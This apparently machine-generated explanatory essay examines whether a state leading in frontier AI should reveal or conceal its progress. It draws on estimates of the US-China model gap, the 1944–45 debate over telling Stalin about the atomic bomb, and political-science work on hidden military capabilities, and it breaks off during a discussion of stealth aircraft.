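# Whether a state leading in AI should reveal or conceal its progress

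## What could a leading state reveal or conceal?

A state that leads its rivals in artificial intelligence (AI) has to decide how much of its progress to let them see. Governments have long faced the same choice with weapons, displaying some and hiding others. They now face it with AI because several American companies openly aim to build systems that outperform people at most or all cognitive work, and some strategists think the first state to have such systems could dominate the rest. AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), and AI far better than people at nearly all of it is called superintelligence. Most of the discussion concerns the United States, which currently leads, and China, which is second, but China would face much the same choice if it led.

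### Frontier models and what goes into them

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Such a model contains a very long list of numbers, called model weights, that determine how it turns an input (such as a question) into an output (such as an answer). During training, the developer starts with more or less random weights and adjusts them using an enormous quantity of text and other data until the outputs are good. The next flagship model of the Chinese company Z.ai has roughly 3 trillion parameters, the usual measure of a model's size, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

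Training an AI model takes specialised chips, electricity, data, methods and skilled people, some of which are much easier to hide than others. Chips and power lines occupy a fixed physical site, while an employee who knows a method can take it elsewhere. A trained model's weights are stored in a computer file, and anyone who copies the file has the model without having paid for the training. Some developers publish the weights, which makes their models "open-weight". When the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested an open-weight Z.ai model in mid-2026, its staff downloaded the weights from a public website and ran the model on their own servers. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models private and sell access over the internet, but a competitor can still collect a model's answers and train its own model on them, a technique called distillation.

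### How large the American lead is

A lead in AI is usually measured as the number of months since the leader first had a model as good as the follower's best one today. CAISI used this method in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). It tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, in mathematics, science, software and hacking. It then placed the model on a single scale with earlier ones, using a statistical technique that allows for the difficulty of each test. An extra 400 points on this scale multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, which would raise an even chance of success to about ten in eleven. GLM-5.2 scored level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which dates from December 2025, so what was probably the best open-weight model of its day was six months behind.

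The latest general estimate is also six months. Volz and Metz (2026) reported in *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge*, a New York Times article of September 23, that Western experts generally put the United States around that far ahead in leading models. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, found that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. It also found that every model at the frontier in that time was American.

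The figure is uncertain because it depends on the test. GLM-5.2 was six months behind overall but only about four in hacking, where it matched an Anthropic model from February. On three sets of mathematics problems, CAISI found no meaningful lead, since the Chinese and American models it compared all scored 95% or more. On a software test that CAISI keeps private, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and the best American model scored 80%. Developers can tune a model to tests they have seen, which may be why *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found open-weight models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. An earlier Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was about eight months behind when CAISI examined it in April 2026.

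The gap can look very different when measured in points. In October 2026 Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 3% of the score on a public leaderboard, down from about 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year, according to *最新报告：美国对华AI领先优势降至3%，历史最低* (2026) from the Chinese news site 观察者网. The best Chinese model scored 81.1 points and the best American one 83.4. The faster the frontier advances, the fewer months a given gap in points represents. Epoch AI found that its own index had risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that rate a gap of 8 points equals seven months of progress. But when Epoch AI compared open-weight with closed models from January to May 2026, the average gap was 8 points and the average delay was four months.

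Chinese developers describe a smaller gap with American models than government testers do. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between two of Anthropic's spring models for coding, while CAISI found it well below an older Anthropic model on a software test that could not have leaked into its training. Moonshot, another Chinese company, described its July 2026 model, Kimi K3, as comparable to the best American models, according to Chris McGuire in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. For hacking, however, the British and American government testers' *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it significantly below the most recent frontier models. Even when a product is on open sale, its maker and two governments can disagree about how good it is. None of these estimates covers models that companies have finished but not shown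 to outsiders.

Some of the follower's capability may come from the leader. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese capability into a home-grown part (domestic chips, talent and data) and a part derived from the United States through routes such as smuggled chips, distillation and espionage. In a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), Republican chairmen likewise found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The Chinese news site calls the accusation groundless. Unnamed sources in The Business Times lend it some support, blaming the late arrival of Z.ai's next flagship partly on better American safeguards against distillation. If they are right, the lead may widen over the winter.

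### Six facts and four audiences

"Progress" covers at least six different facts, and a state can show one of them while hiding the others.

| Fact | A way to show it | What a rival would still not know |
|---|---|---|
| That a project exists | A public announcement | Its scale, and whether it is getting anywhere |
| Its size and location | Visits to the data centre | What the chips are computing |
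| What the models can do | Tests by outsiders | Whether a stronger model exists |
| How fast they improve | Dated scores for successive models | Whether the pace comes from more chips or better methods |
| How the developer makes them | Papers on training methods | What the next model will be able to do |
| What the state means to do with them | A law, a treaty or a public pledge | Whether the pledge would survive a shift in power |

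Companies already reveal some facts about their models and conceal others. Anyone can pay to find out what Anthropic's models on sale can do, but Epoch AI's published data lists the amount of computation used to train most of them as "unknown", and marks its figure for OpenAI's GPT-5 as speculative. For R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, Epoch gives a confident estimate of 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. DeepSeek, the follower in this case, is more open about computation than the American leaders, which mainly reveal what their models can do.

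The location of even a famous project can be hard to determine. Chinese companies rent computing power abroad, and The Business Times, citing The New York Times, reports that a firm named Speedmatrix ran American chips in a Malaysian data centre for Alibaba, the Chinese technology group. The pace of work tends to become public without the company intending it. People familiar with the matter told reporters what neither Z.ai nor Moonshot had announced, that Z.ai's flagship was behind schedule and that Moonshot expects the interval between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses its overseas computing.

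Intentions differ from the other five because nobody can inspect or measure them. A rival can count chips from a satellite or test a model, but it has to infer what a government would do with a more powerful system from what that government says and does now.

Who sees a disclosure matters as much as what it contains. Rival governments want to know whether to worry, and allies want to know whether they can rely on the leader and perhaps share in what it has. Thieves, whether spies, criminals or competitors, want model weights and methods, and have little use for a general impression of strength. The public, including voters, customers and investors, is also an audience. A state that reveals some facts to some of these audiences and hides the rest practises selective disclosure. The House Homeland Security Committee did this on a small scale when it published its findings on Chinese models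 but kept one annex classified. CAISI shares test results with its British counterpart, and it has tested American models with some of their safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers cannot do. But the audiences are hard to keep apart, because anything Washington tells American voters also reaches Beijing.

### Companies hold much of the information

In the United States, private companies, not the government, build frontier AI. They hold the weights, know the training methods, and choose when to release a model and which test scores to publish with it. The government knows its own military plans and what its spies have learned about others. It can test models, buy them, restrict chip exports and pass laws, but it cannot disclose a training method that only a company knows. Companies need customers and capital, so their reasons to reveal or conceal progress differ from a defence ministry's.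 Whether the country reveals or conceals its progress therefore depends partly on what a few companies do.

Rivals may not distinguish between a state's AI capabilities and those of its private companies. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, a study of how the United States could persuade others that it would not use powerful AI against their survival, give three reasons why private ownership does little to reassure them. First, the government can buy strategic capabilities from independent firms, and it has already made awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million. Second, it might form closer ties with the companies later. Third, foreign governments might believe that close ties exist when they do not. After Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo became superhuman at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers repeatedly treated the company's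 abilities as an extension of American state power.

The United States and China each suspect the other's AI companies of acting for the state. Z.ai is listed in Hong Kong, but the House Homeland Security Committee describes the free release of Chinese models as a deliberate strategy backed by state policy and capital. A foreign government can therefore take an executive's boast as a statement of national strength, whether or not the executive's own government wanted to make one.

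### What disclosure can do

Five terms recur in the argument over what a leader should show.

Deterrence means preventing an act by threatening a response that would make it not worth doing. Nuclear powers have refrained from attacking one another because each expects retaliation in kind. Reassurance means persuading a rival that it will not be harmed if it holds back. As examples, Patell and Guest cite times in the Cold War when the United States arranged its nuclear forces for stability and gave up some capacity to win a nuclear war.

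A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming more dangerous later, even though the rival is not about to attack. In the early 1960s, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme before it could produce a weapon. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares the fears behind that plan with those that AI might arouse. Sabotage is damage to a rival's project short of open war, such as a covert cyberattack that spoils a training run. The paper proposes mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which states would deter bids for AI dominance by threatening such sabotage.

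The last term is decisive strategic advantage, a superiority that lets one state get its way against all others and keep that position. A state would have it if, for example, its AI could locate every enemy missile submarine and mobile launcher and its defences could stop any missiles that survived its attack, so that no one could retaliate. Nobody has shown that AI can give a state this advantage. Patell and Guest think it is far from clear that it ever will, but they point out that a government might still go to war over the prospect.

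Two invented cases show why the leader's choice is hard. In the first, a rival's intelligence service has wrongly concluded that the leader is months away from a decisive strategic advantage, and the rival's generals are preparing to strike the leader's data centres. In fact, the leader's best model writes excellent software but is no help in finding submarines. The leader lets the rival's experts test the model and inspect the site. The experts report that the danger is much smaller than they had feared, and the generals stand down.

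In the second case, the rival believes the two countries are roughly level. To discourage an attack on an ally, the leading state demonstrates a system that can break into military networks at will. The rival's government had not known such a system existed. It concludes that it may be unable to defend itself within a year, and it attacks while it still can.

The effect of a disclosure depends on what the rival believed beforehand and which way the news moves those beliefs. Patell and Guest list three things a rival may be unsure about: whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the leader is on course to get one, and whether the leader would use it to destroy other states. Suppose a rival gives each of these even odds, with each estimate conditional on the ones before it. It then puts the danger at one in eight. A demonstration that convinces the rival of the first two raises its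 estimate of the danger to one in two. If the leader adds a pledge of restraint that halves the rival's estimate on the third, the figure falls to one in four, still twice what it was before the demonstration. If an inspection instead cut the rival's original estimate on the second to one in ten, the figure would fall from one in eight to one in forty. Real governments do not calculate so neatly, and a rival's decision to attack would also depend on what it expected to lose in the war.

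## Should the United States have told the Soviet Union about the atomic bomb?

The United States faced a similar choice during the Second World War, when it was building the atomic bomb with British help in what became known as the Manhattan Project. It had not told the Soviet Union, its ally against Germany, about the project. From the spring of 1944 to the autumn of 1945, a small group of officials and scientists argued over whether to tell Joseph Stalin, the Soviet leader. They could only guess what he already knew and how long the American lead would last.

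Their proposals differed in what the United States would reveal. Some wanted to tell Stalin only that the bomb existed, while others wanted to publish the science behind it or offer a plan for controlling it jointly. No proposal began with handing over the bomb's design.

### Bohr's plan and the Hyde Park agreement

Niels Bohr, a Danish physicist who had escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and advised the bomb's designers, raised the question with both President Franklin Roosevelt and Prime Minister Winston Churchill. According to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the programme, Bohr knew that the Soviets had been aware of the work since 1942, and he was convinced that they would do everything they could to catch up. In a memorandum to Roosevelt in July 1944, he argued for approaching the Soviet Union before the bomb was ready. The Americans and British would reveal that the project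 existed and offer talks on control, but give no technical details. In return, Bohr hoped for an agreement under which all the powers would open their industry, including their military preparations, to one another. He thought they would accept this only if it protected them all from the new weapon. He later argued for openness in public in *Bohr Letter to UN* (1950).

The British prime minister, Winston Churchill, had already angrily rejected Bohr's idea when they met in London in May 1944. Roosevelt listened to Bohr sympathetically in August, but sided with Churchill when the two leaders met a month later at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York. The agreement they signed there, *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), rejected the proposal to inform the world with a view to international control, and extended Anglo-American collaboration beyond the end of the war. They also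 ordered enquiries into Bohr to make sure that he leaked nothing to the Russians. Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime science, wrote that week in a *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944) that he and General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, saw little danger of a leak.

The secrecy also hampered the American government. After Roosevelt died in April 1945, the officials responsible for the bomb had no authenticated copy of the agreement, and Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, had to ask the British for one. In *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*, Churchill enclosed a photograph of it that a trusted officer had flown out.

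### Bush and Conant: publish the science, demand inspection

Bush and his colleague James Conant, a chemist, did not know about the agreement Roosevelt had signed with Churchill when they went to Stimson on 19 September 1944. They told him that the government should release selected information about the bomb, because a free country could not keep the secret for long. Bush learned of the agreement within days. He complained in another *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* that the president had negotiated without his American advisers and had thought the matter "only part way through".

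Bush feared that an Anglo-American monopoly might drive the Soviets to extraordinary efforts to build their own bomb and eventually lead to a catastrophic war, according to a history from OSTI, the US Energy Department's office for scientific information. As an alternative, he and Conant proposed to Stimson on 30 September that the United States publish everything except the manufacturing and military details once it had demonstrated the first bomb. An international body would then oversee a free exchange of scientific information, with unimpeded access to laboratories, factories and military sites throughout the world. In return for sharing its science, the United States would be able to have Soviet sites inspected.

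This plan differed from Bohr's mainly in timing, since Stalin would hear nothing until the bomb had gone off. Bush and Conant believed that the American lead was short and might soon lose its value, because much more powerful hydrogen bombs could follow. *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr 2005), a collection of declassified documents, cites the historians Martin Sherwin and James Hershberg, who think Bush and Conant wrote to correct Roosevelt's "cavalier" belief that the monopoly could survive the war.

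### Disclosure as something to sell

Harry Truman, Roosevelt's successor, learned the full scope of the project on 25 April 1945. In *Memorandum discussed with the President*, Stimson (1945) told him that no other nation could reach the American position for some years. But scientists in many countries knew parts of the process, and Stimson thought it "practically certain" that the monopoly would end. By mid-May he was also considering the bomb as diplomatic leverage, and in diary entries that Burr includes, he called it a "master card" in dealing with Moscow.

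Stimson chaired the Interim Committee, a mostly civilian group that advised on the bomb's use and future. At its meeting on 31 May, the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer suggested a free exchange of information on the peaceful uses of atomic energy. General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, went further and suggested inviting two prominent Soviet scientists to watch the first test, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Interim Committee* (2014). He asked for nothing in return, and the scientists would have learned that the bomb existed and worked, but not how to make one.

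James Byrnes, Truman's representative on the committee and soon his secretary of state, objected because he expected Stalin to ask to join the partnership if the Americans told him anything, even in general terms. Byrnes wanted to push ahead with research and production to stay in front, while working to improve political relations. Most of those present agreed to protect the secrets for the time being, though they conceded that the monopoly could not last long.

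When they met on 6 June, Stimson and Truman planned to tell the Soviets about the bomb only once it had worked, and to make any atomic partnership depend on "the settlement of the Polish, Rumanian, Yugoslavian, and Manchurian problems". These were political concessions, whereas Bush and Conant had wanted inspection in return for information. If the Soviets raised the subject at the coming summit in Potsdam, Truman would stall, according to OSTI.

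### The scientists' objections

A committee at the project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, led by the Nobel laureate James Franck, rejected this approach on 11 June. *The Franck Report* (1945) opposed a surprise attack on Japan and proposed showing the bomb to the world first, in a desert or on a barren island. The scientists hoped that revealing the weapon's existence and power this way would build enough trust to negotiate international control, which they thought would be much harder if the United States had already bombed a city without warning.

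The Franck committee's advice to reveal the bomb depended on the prospects for an agreement on control. It expected a serious arms race to begin no later than the morning after the first demonstration. If there was little chance of an agreement, the committee thought the government should avoid even an early demonstration, because silence would at least delay the race. Project authorities were angry enough to ink out some sentences in every copy of its report.

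Oppenheimer and three other physicists on the Interim Committee's scientific panel saw no acceptable alternative to using the bomb on Japan, but they too wanted to tell the Soviets beforehand. *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945) recommended telling Russia, France and China that the work had made considerable progress and that weapons might be ready during the war, and asking them only for suggestions on how to cooperate. On 21 June the Interim Committee, which had accepted that cooperation after the war would need Soviet confidence, recommended that Truman tell Stalin about the project at Potsdam.

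### What Truman said at Potsdam

Stimson described the planned disclosure to British and Canadian officials on 4 July. He worried that relations would suffer if Truman kept silent at the summit and the United States used the bomb a few weeks later. *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (Bundy and Makins, 1945) records his advice to watch the mood at the conference first. If the Soviets were frank on other questions, Truman might say that the United States was developing atomic fission for war, would soon try to use a weapon, and, if it worked, would want to discuss how to handle it in the interests of peace. If Stalin asked for details, Truman would decline to give them.

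Stimson became more cautious at Potsdam, shaken by the repression he saw in Soviet-occupied Germany. On 21 July he gave Truman a paper, *Reflections on the Basic Problems Which Confront Us*, in which he argued that no world organisation could control atomic energy if one of its dominant members was a secret-police state. The United States might therefore have to "go slowly in any disclosures" until the Soviet Union granted the freedoms its constitution promised. Averell Harriman, the ambassador in Moscow, accepted the analysis but doubted that Washington could get the Soviets to change their system. Truman said he agreed with the paper.

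The first test had succeeded on 16 July. After the session on 24 July, Truman spoke to Stalin. No official record of the conversation has been found, so the State Department's *Editor's Note* collects the later accounts of Truman, Byrnes, Churchill and Admiral William Leahy, the president's chief of staff. Truman remembered that he "casually mentioned" a new weapon of unusual destructive force. Byrnes remembered Truman saying he had told Stalin about a new bomb and the plan to use it on Japan. In none of the four accounts did Truman call the weapon atomic or suggest talks about controlling it. Stalin said he was glad to hear of it and hoped the Americans would use it. Leahy had the impression that Stalin did not know what Truman was talking about.

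Truman disclosed less than Stimson's plan of 4 July allowed. Byrnes later said on television that this was partly because neither he nor Truman was anxious, after the test, for the Soviets to enter the war against Japan, according to NZPA-Reuter's *War-time Ally Mistrusted*.

### After Hiroshima

The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August. On 12 August it published the Smyth Report, an official history of the project by the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. Wellerstein (2012), in *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report*, describes the report's delicate balance between openness and secrecy. Smyth explained the physics and the main ways of producing the explosive material, but not the design of the bomb. This was close to the publication that Bush and Conant had proposed, but without the inspection they had wanted in return.

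A month later Stimson reversed his position again. In his 11 September *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, Stimson (1945) concluded that using the bomb to press for changes in the Soviet system would not work, because the Soviets would resent the demand. He now proposed a direct offer to Moscow, after consulting Britain. The United States would stop making and improving bombs and impound the ones it had. The Soviets and the British would also stop work, and none of the three would use a bomb unless all agreed. The plan might also include an exchange of future peaceful benefits. Patterson, in *Proposed Action for Control of Atomic Bombs*, pointed out to Truman that it did not include sharing the methods for producing bombs.

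Stimson admitted that he was gambling on Soviet good faith and that the Soviets might get the bomb slightly sooner. He thought it riskier to go on negotiating with "this weapon rather ostentatiously on our hip", because that would deepen their suspicion, speed up their work, and make an agreement much harder to reach once they had the bomb.

Truman's cabinet disagreed about the proposal when it met on 21 September. Robert Patterson, who was about to succeed Stimson, supported it in full. James Forrestal, the navy secretary, opposed it. According to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Secretaries of State, War, and Navy* (1945), Forrestal asked in October whether the country was going to turn the bomb over to "a piece of paper". Byrnes wanted to see "a decent peace" before any international discussion of the bomb. Stimson had argued for discussing the bomb first, because he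 believed that how it was handled would decide whether relations with Moscow were good or bad.

Byrnes's side largely prevailed. Truman announced in October that he would begin talks on control with Britain and Canada, but that the talks would not cover manufacturing secrets. In November, officials asked what to do with American bombs during negotiations. *Supplementing Memorandum of November 5*, by Bush and Groves, assumed that the country would continue to make the explosive material, at least for the present. The control plan the United States took to the United Nations in June 1946 would have let it keep its bombs until inspection was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the talks failed.

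### What Stalin already knew

Soviet intelligence had been following the work since 1941, when an agent in London passed on British plans for a uranium bomb. Its most valuable source was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist and communist who worked on the British project and moved in 1944 to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist, and David Greenglass, a machinist, also passed information from Los Alamos. By June 1945 Fuchs had given his courier a description of the plutonium bomb and told the Soviets that a test was coming. Stalin therefore had good reason not to ask Truman any questions at Potsdam. Marshal Georgy Zhukov, who was there, recalled that Stalin talked that evening about telling his own scientists to hurry.

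The secrecy had also drawn attention to the research. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that the work had become secret and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project.

Fuchs did not confess until 1950, so the people who argued over disclosure in 1945 did not know how much Stalin had learned. Truman and Stimson hoped to trade knowledge of the bomb for concessions in Poland and elsewhere, but Stalin had little reason to make concessions for information his agents were already sending him. He might have made them in return for a promise about American production or use of the bomb, which spies could not provide, but Stimson did not propose such a promise until September 1945.

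### How long the monopoly lasted

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and six weeks after the first American test. Each American forecast in the table runs from the month it was made.

| Who made the forecast, and when | Forecast | Implied date of a Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Bush and Conant, September 1944 | Three or four years | Late 1947 to late 1948 |
| Industrialists advising the Interim Committee, June 1945 | A lead of three to ten years | Mid-1948 to mid-1955 |
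| Experts advising Stimson, September 1945 | Four to 20 years | September 1949 to September 1965 |
| Central Intelligence Agency, July 1949 | Mid-1953 most likely | Mid-1953 |

Bush and Conant expected a Soviet bomb about a year too early. The first Soviet test came 13 days before the earliest date that Stimson's experts thought possible. The intelligence agency's forecast, made less than two months before the test, was wrong by nearly four years. Groves was among those who expected a long American monopoly. He put great weight on Soviet industrial weakness and on American and British control of the known high-grade uranium ore, but the Soviets found ways round both.

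Historians commonly estimate that espionage saved the Soviets a year or two. Their first bomb closely followed the American plutonium design, but they still had to mine uranium and build reactors, which took most of the four years between the first American and Soviet tests. Even with perfect secrecy, the American monopoly would probably have lasted no more than five or six years.

The Soviets tried to hide the test that showed they had caught up with the United States. American aircraft picked up radioactive dust from it, and Truman chose to make the test public in September 1949.

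### Would an early disclosure have changed Stalin's policy?

Telling Stalin in 1944 that the project existed would have done the United States almost no harm, because he already knew, and it might have done some good. Stimson argued that distrust would make the Soviets work harder and make a later agreement less likely, and Stalin could see that his allies were hiding the weapon from him. Burr cites Sherwin's observation that the Franck committee and Truman's advisers both expected an atomic attack on Japan to shock the Soviets. The advisers hoped the shock would make Moscow easier to deal with, while the committee feared it would ruin the chance of international control.

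The timing of Stalin's decisions gives this argument some support, because the bomb's use seems to have influenced him far more than the reports of its existence had. He had known about the American work for years, but until the summer of 1945 he gave his own project only modest resources. On 20 August, two weeks after Hiroshima, he put it under a special committee led by Lavrenty Beria, his secret police chief, and made it a top priority.

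But the same facts can support silence. Beria had suspected that some of the intelligence was disinformation meant to waste Soviet resources. Roosevelt would have removed that doubt by telling Stalin in 1944 that the bomb was likely to work and important enough to need joint control. The Soviet crash programme might then have started a year earlier. Marshall's invitation carried less of this risk, because Stalin would have learned from the July test only what he learned from Hiroshima three weeks later.

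David Holloway, whose *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) is a history of the Soviet project, doubts that an offer of international control would have succeeded. He thinks Stalin would have wanted his own bomb even if the Americans had been open with him, because Stalin saw it as a matter of power between states. Any serious control scheme also needed inspectors, and Stalin's police state was very unlikely to admit them on the terms Bush and Conant had in mind.

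The failed talks of 1946 are weaker evidence against early disclosure than they seem. By then the United States had used the bomb twice and was asking the Soviets to accept inspection while it kept its own weapons. Stimson would have offered an immediate halt on both sides. But his plan would have left the United States with finished bombs in storage and the Soviet Union with none, and it included no way to check that either side had stopped. Stalin would probably have refused this too, or agreed and carried on in secret. On balance, an early disclosure would have done little harm but probably would not have prevented the arms race. The stronger argument for it is that it might have made the race less bitter, but nobody can test that.

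### A project that the government controlled

Private companies built much of the Manhattan Project. The industrialists who advised the Interim Committee came from DuPont, Tennessee Eastman, Westinghouse and Union Carbide, according to *The Manhattan Project*. But the companies worked under government contracts, the government was their only customer for the bomb, and the army decided what they could say. Truman could therefore choose what to tell Stalin, and Stimson could propose halting American production, without the companies' consent. A president who wanted to offer a halt in frontier AI would first have to bind several competing companies that have investors and paying customers.

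Much of the debate in 1944 and 1945 was about whether to admit that the project existed. That question hardly arises with AI, since the companies announce their aims and sell their models. Only the proposals for sharing methods and for joint control still have a clear counterpart. AI also has no obvious equivalent of the July 1945 test, after which everyone who knew of it agreed that the weapon worked. A rival has to judge AI from a long series of products and test scores.

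The atomic case is most useful as a warning about how long a government can take to make an offer. Bush and Conant wanted to use the years of monopoly to negotiate, but Washington took more than 20 months to get from their memorandum to a formal offer at the United Nations. A four-year lead left time for that. If the American lead in AI is about six months, a government moving at the same pace would make its offer long after a rival had matched the models the United States had at the start.

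## When does an advantage work better if the rival knows of it?

Truman and Stimson wanted the atomic bomb to influence Stalin, and a weapon can influence a rival only if the rival knows about it. But some advantages stop working once the rival learns of them and can prepare. Political scientists have studied this trade-off mostly through Cold War weapons, and their work helps identify which parts of an AI lead a state could safely reveal.

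### Why rivals do not simply tell each other how strong they are

Both sides lose something in a war, so two governments should usually be able to find a settlement that each prefers to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why they sometimes fight anyway. Suppose two states are dividing $100, and a war would give the winner all of it but cost each side $20. If both think the odds are even, each expects $30 from fighting, and any split that gives both more than $30 is better than war. If each is certain of winning, each expects $80, and no split can give both that much.

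Because both sides lose something by fighting, a deal is still possible when they are somewhat overconfident. With these numbers, it becomes impossible only if their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 140%, as they would if each side put its chances at 75%.

Hidden strength can cause a disagreement of this size. Each government knows things about its own forces that the other does not, and the two could avoid a war by sharing what they know. But each also wants a good bargain, so a weak state may exaggerate its strength to win concessions, and a strong one may hide its strength to keep the benefit of surprise. A rival therefore learns nothing from a bare announcement, since a government would say whatever got it the best result. In July 1914 Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate military action against Serbia. Germany's foreign secretary had already predicted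 "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warning had little effect.

A rival will believe a claim of strength if it can check the claim, or if the claim comes with a costly signal, an act that a weaker or less determined state would be unwilling to take. Fearon's examples include building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances and making public commitments that would embarrass a leader who broke them. Some of these acts can themselves make war more likely.

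Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Japan had no safe way to convince Russia of its military advantage. Russia had no reason to trust Japanese boasts, and Japan would have been less likely to win if it had explained how it planned to do so. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win a war, while Japan's chief of staff put Japan's chances at 50% if it attacked at once. Japan had excellent intelligence on Russian forces in the region and knew how much its own army had improved. Almost all historians of the war think the Japanese government would have accepted a compromise, but Russia made no real concessions because it did not believe Japan would dare to attack.

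### Advantages that disappear when revealed

Fearon did not work out the theory of concealed capabilities in detail. Green and Long (2020) took up the problem in *Conceal or Reveal?* for "clandestine capabilities", military advantages that lose some or all of their value once the rival knows of them. For example, a technique for breaking into a computer through a software flaw may stop working once the owner repairs the flaw, whereas a new tank still works if the enemy has read about it.

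An earlier article, *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017), compares the problem to the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life if anyone attacks the country, but the machine deters nobody because the Soviets have not yet told anyone about it. The Soviets in the film could have announced the machine without weakening it, whereas a state that proves it can disable a rival's missiles may teach the rival how to protect them.

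Green and Long argue that a state sometimes gains by revealing such capabilities, whereas most earlier scholars assumed that states would keep them hidden. In their account, a state has the most reason to reveal a capability if it has another way to do the same job and the rival would struggle to counter the capability quickly. It has the most reason to hide the capability if neither is true. If only one is true, the state has to weigh how long the rival would need to counter the capability against how much losing it would hurt.

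The Reagan administration revealed a capability that was hard to counter and allegedly concealed one that was easier to counter. In 1983, after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner, the administration released intercepted radio traffic to show that Moscow was lying about how it had happened. The United States had other ways to listen to Soviet forces. To prevent further interception, the Soviets would have had to change their communications procedures and encryption, which was expensive and which their air defence bureaucracy was likely to resist. But the United States allegedly kept quiet about CANOPY WING, an electronic warfare programme for disrupting Soviet command systems, including those that controlled nuclear weapons, because the Soviets could have repaired the weaknesses it exploited fairly easily. The evidence for this programme comes from East German intelligence.

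Green and Long's most detailed case is the American hunt for Soviet submarines that carried nuclear missiles. Long describes it in *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), an episode of International Security's podcast. In the 1960s the United States became able to track these submarines, which gave it warning of Soviet plans for a major war that it could hardly get any other way. American officials kept the tracking secret because they expected the Soviets to counter it easily if they learned of it. Then John Walker, a Soviet spy in the US Navy, told the Soviets about it. They built missiles with a much longer range and moved the submarines close to home, where they could protect them. The United States lost much of its military advantage without any political benefit, and took a while to find out what had happened.

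By the 1980s it had recovered some of this ability, and this time its admirals talked about it openly, including to Congress. The admirals had become confident that the Soviets would struggle to build quiet submarines even if they knew why they needed them. One former official told Green and Long that the aim was to show the Soviets a mountain of American industrial capability too high to climb. Long thinks the disclosure was fairly effective.

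American officials hid the capability when they expected a quick response and revealed it when they expected a slow one, which fits the theory. But their earlier silence was incomplete. The Center for Naval Analyses' *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security, 1970 to 1985* (1986) concluded that a reasonable analyst would have inferred from official American statements since 1970 that the submarines were targets. The Soviets could therefore guess the American aim long before the admirals boasted about their success. The case also covers only one country and one kind of warfare, so it cannot show how often states follow the rule.

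### When the rival copies instead of defending

A rival may respond to a disclosure by acquiring the same technology. Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) debate this risk in *Correspondence*, where Allison and Herzog raise it as an objection to Green and Long. A state might reveal a weapon because its enemy has no defence against it, and find a few years later that the enemy has built one too.

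One possible answer is to treat copying as another kind of response and ask how long it would take. Soviet industry could not easily build quiet submarines, so it would have had the same difficulty escaping American submarines as imitating them. This answer is weaker when a disclosure reaches many countries at once, because a state trying to impress one slow rival also has to consider the country that could copy it fastest.

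A state can reduce the risk by showing what a weapon does without showing how it works. In *Article Review 145*, a review of Green and Long's article, Holmes (2020) suggests that a navy could reveal that it can hit ships at a certain distance while hiding the technical data on its missiles and sensors. The United States did something like this with stealth aircraft, which are hard to detect by radar.

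### Stealth aircraft and a rigged missile test

The American press reported on stealth research as early as June 1975. In August 1980 the defence secretary, Harold Brown, confirmed that the United States was developing a technology that "alters the military balance significantly". *Selective Disclosure* (Mahnken, 2020) describes his motives as mixed. President Carter was facing an election and had been criticised for cancelling the B-1, a conventional bomber, and the stealth programme would soon need budgets too large to hide. Brown did not say that the government was already building the F-117, a stealth attack aircraft. It flew in 1981 and entered service in 1983, but the Pentagon did not unveil it until November 1988. The Air Force nearly used it against Libya in 1986, but Brown's successor, Caspar Weinberger, did not want to reveal its existence.

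For most of the 1980s, Soviet leaders knew that stealth was real but lacked the details. Green and Long add that American intelligence allegedly fed them misleading technical information. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system that could detect stealth aircraft. According to Mahnken, the Soviet Union was meanwhile raising its air defence budget by 8% a year, leaving less for offensive weapons. Stealth probably explains only part of this increase, because the Soviets had spent heavily on air defence since 1945.

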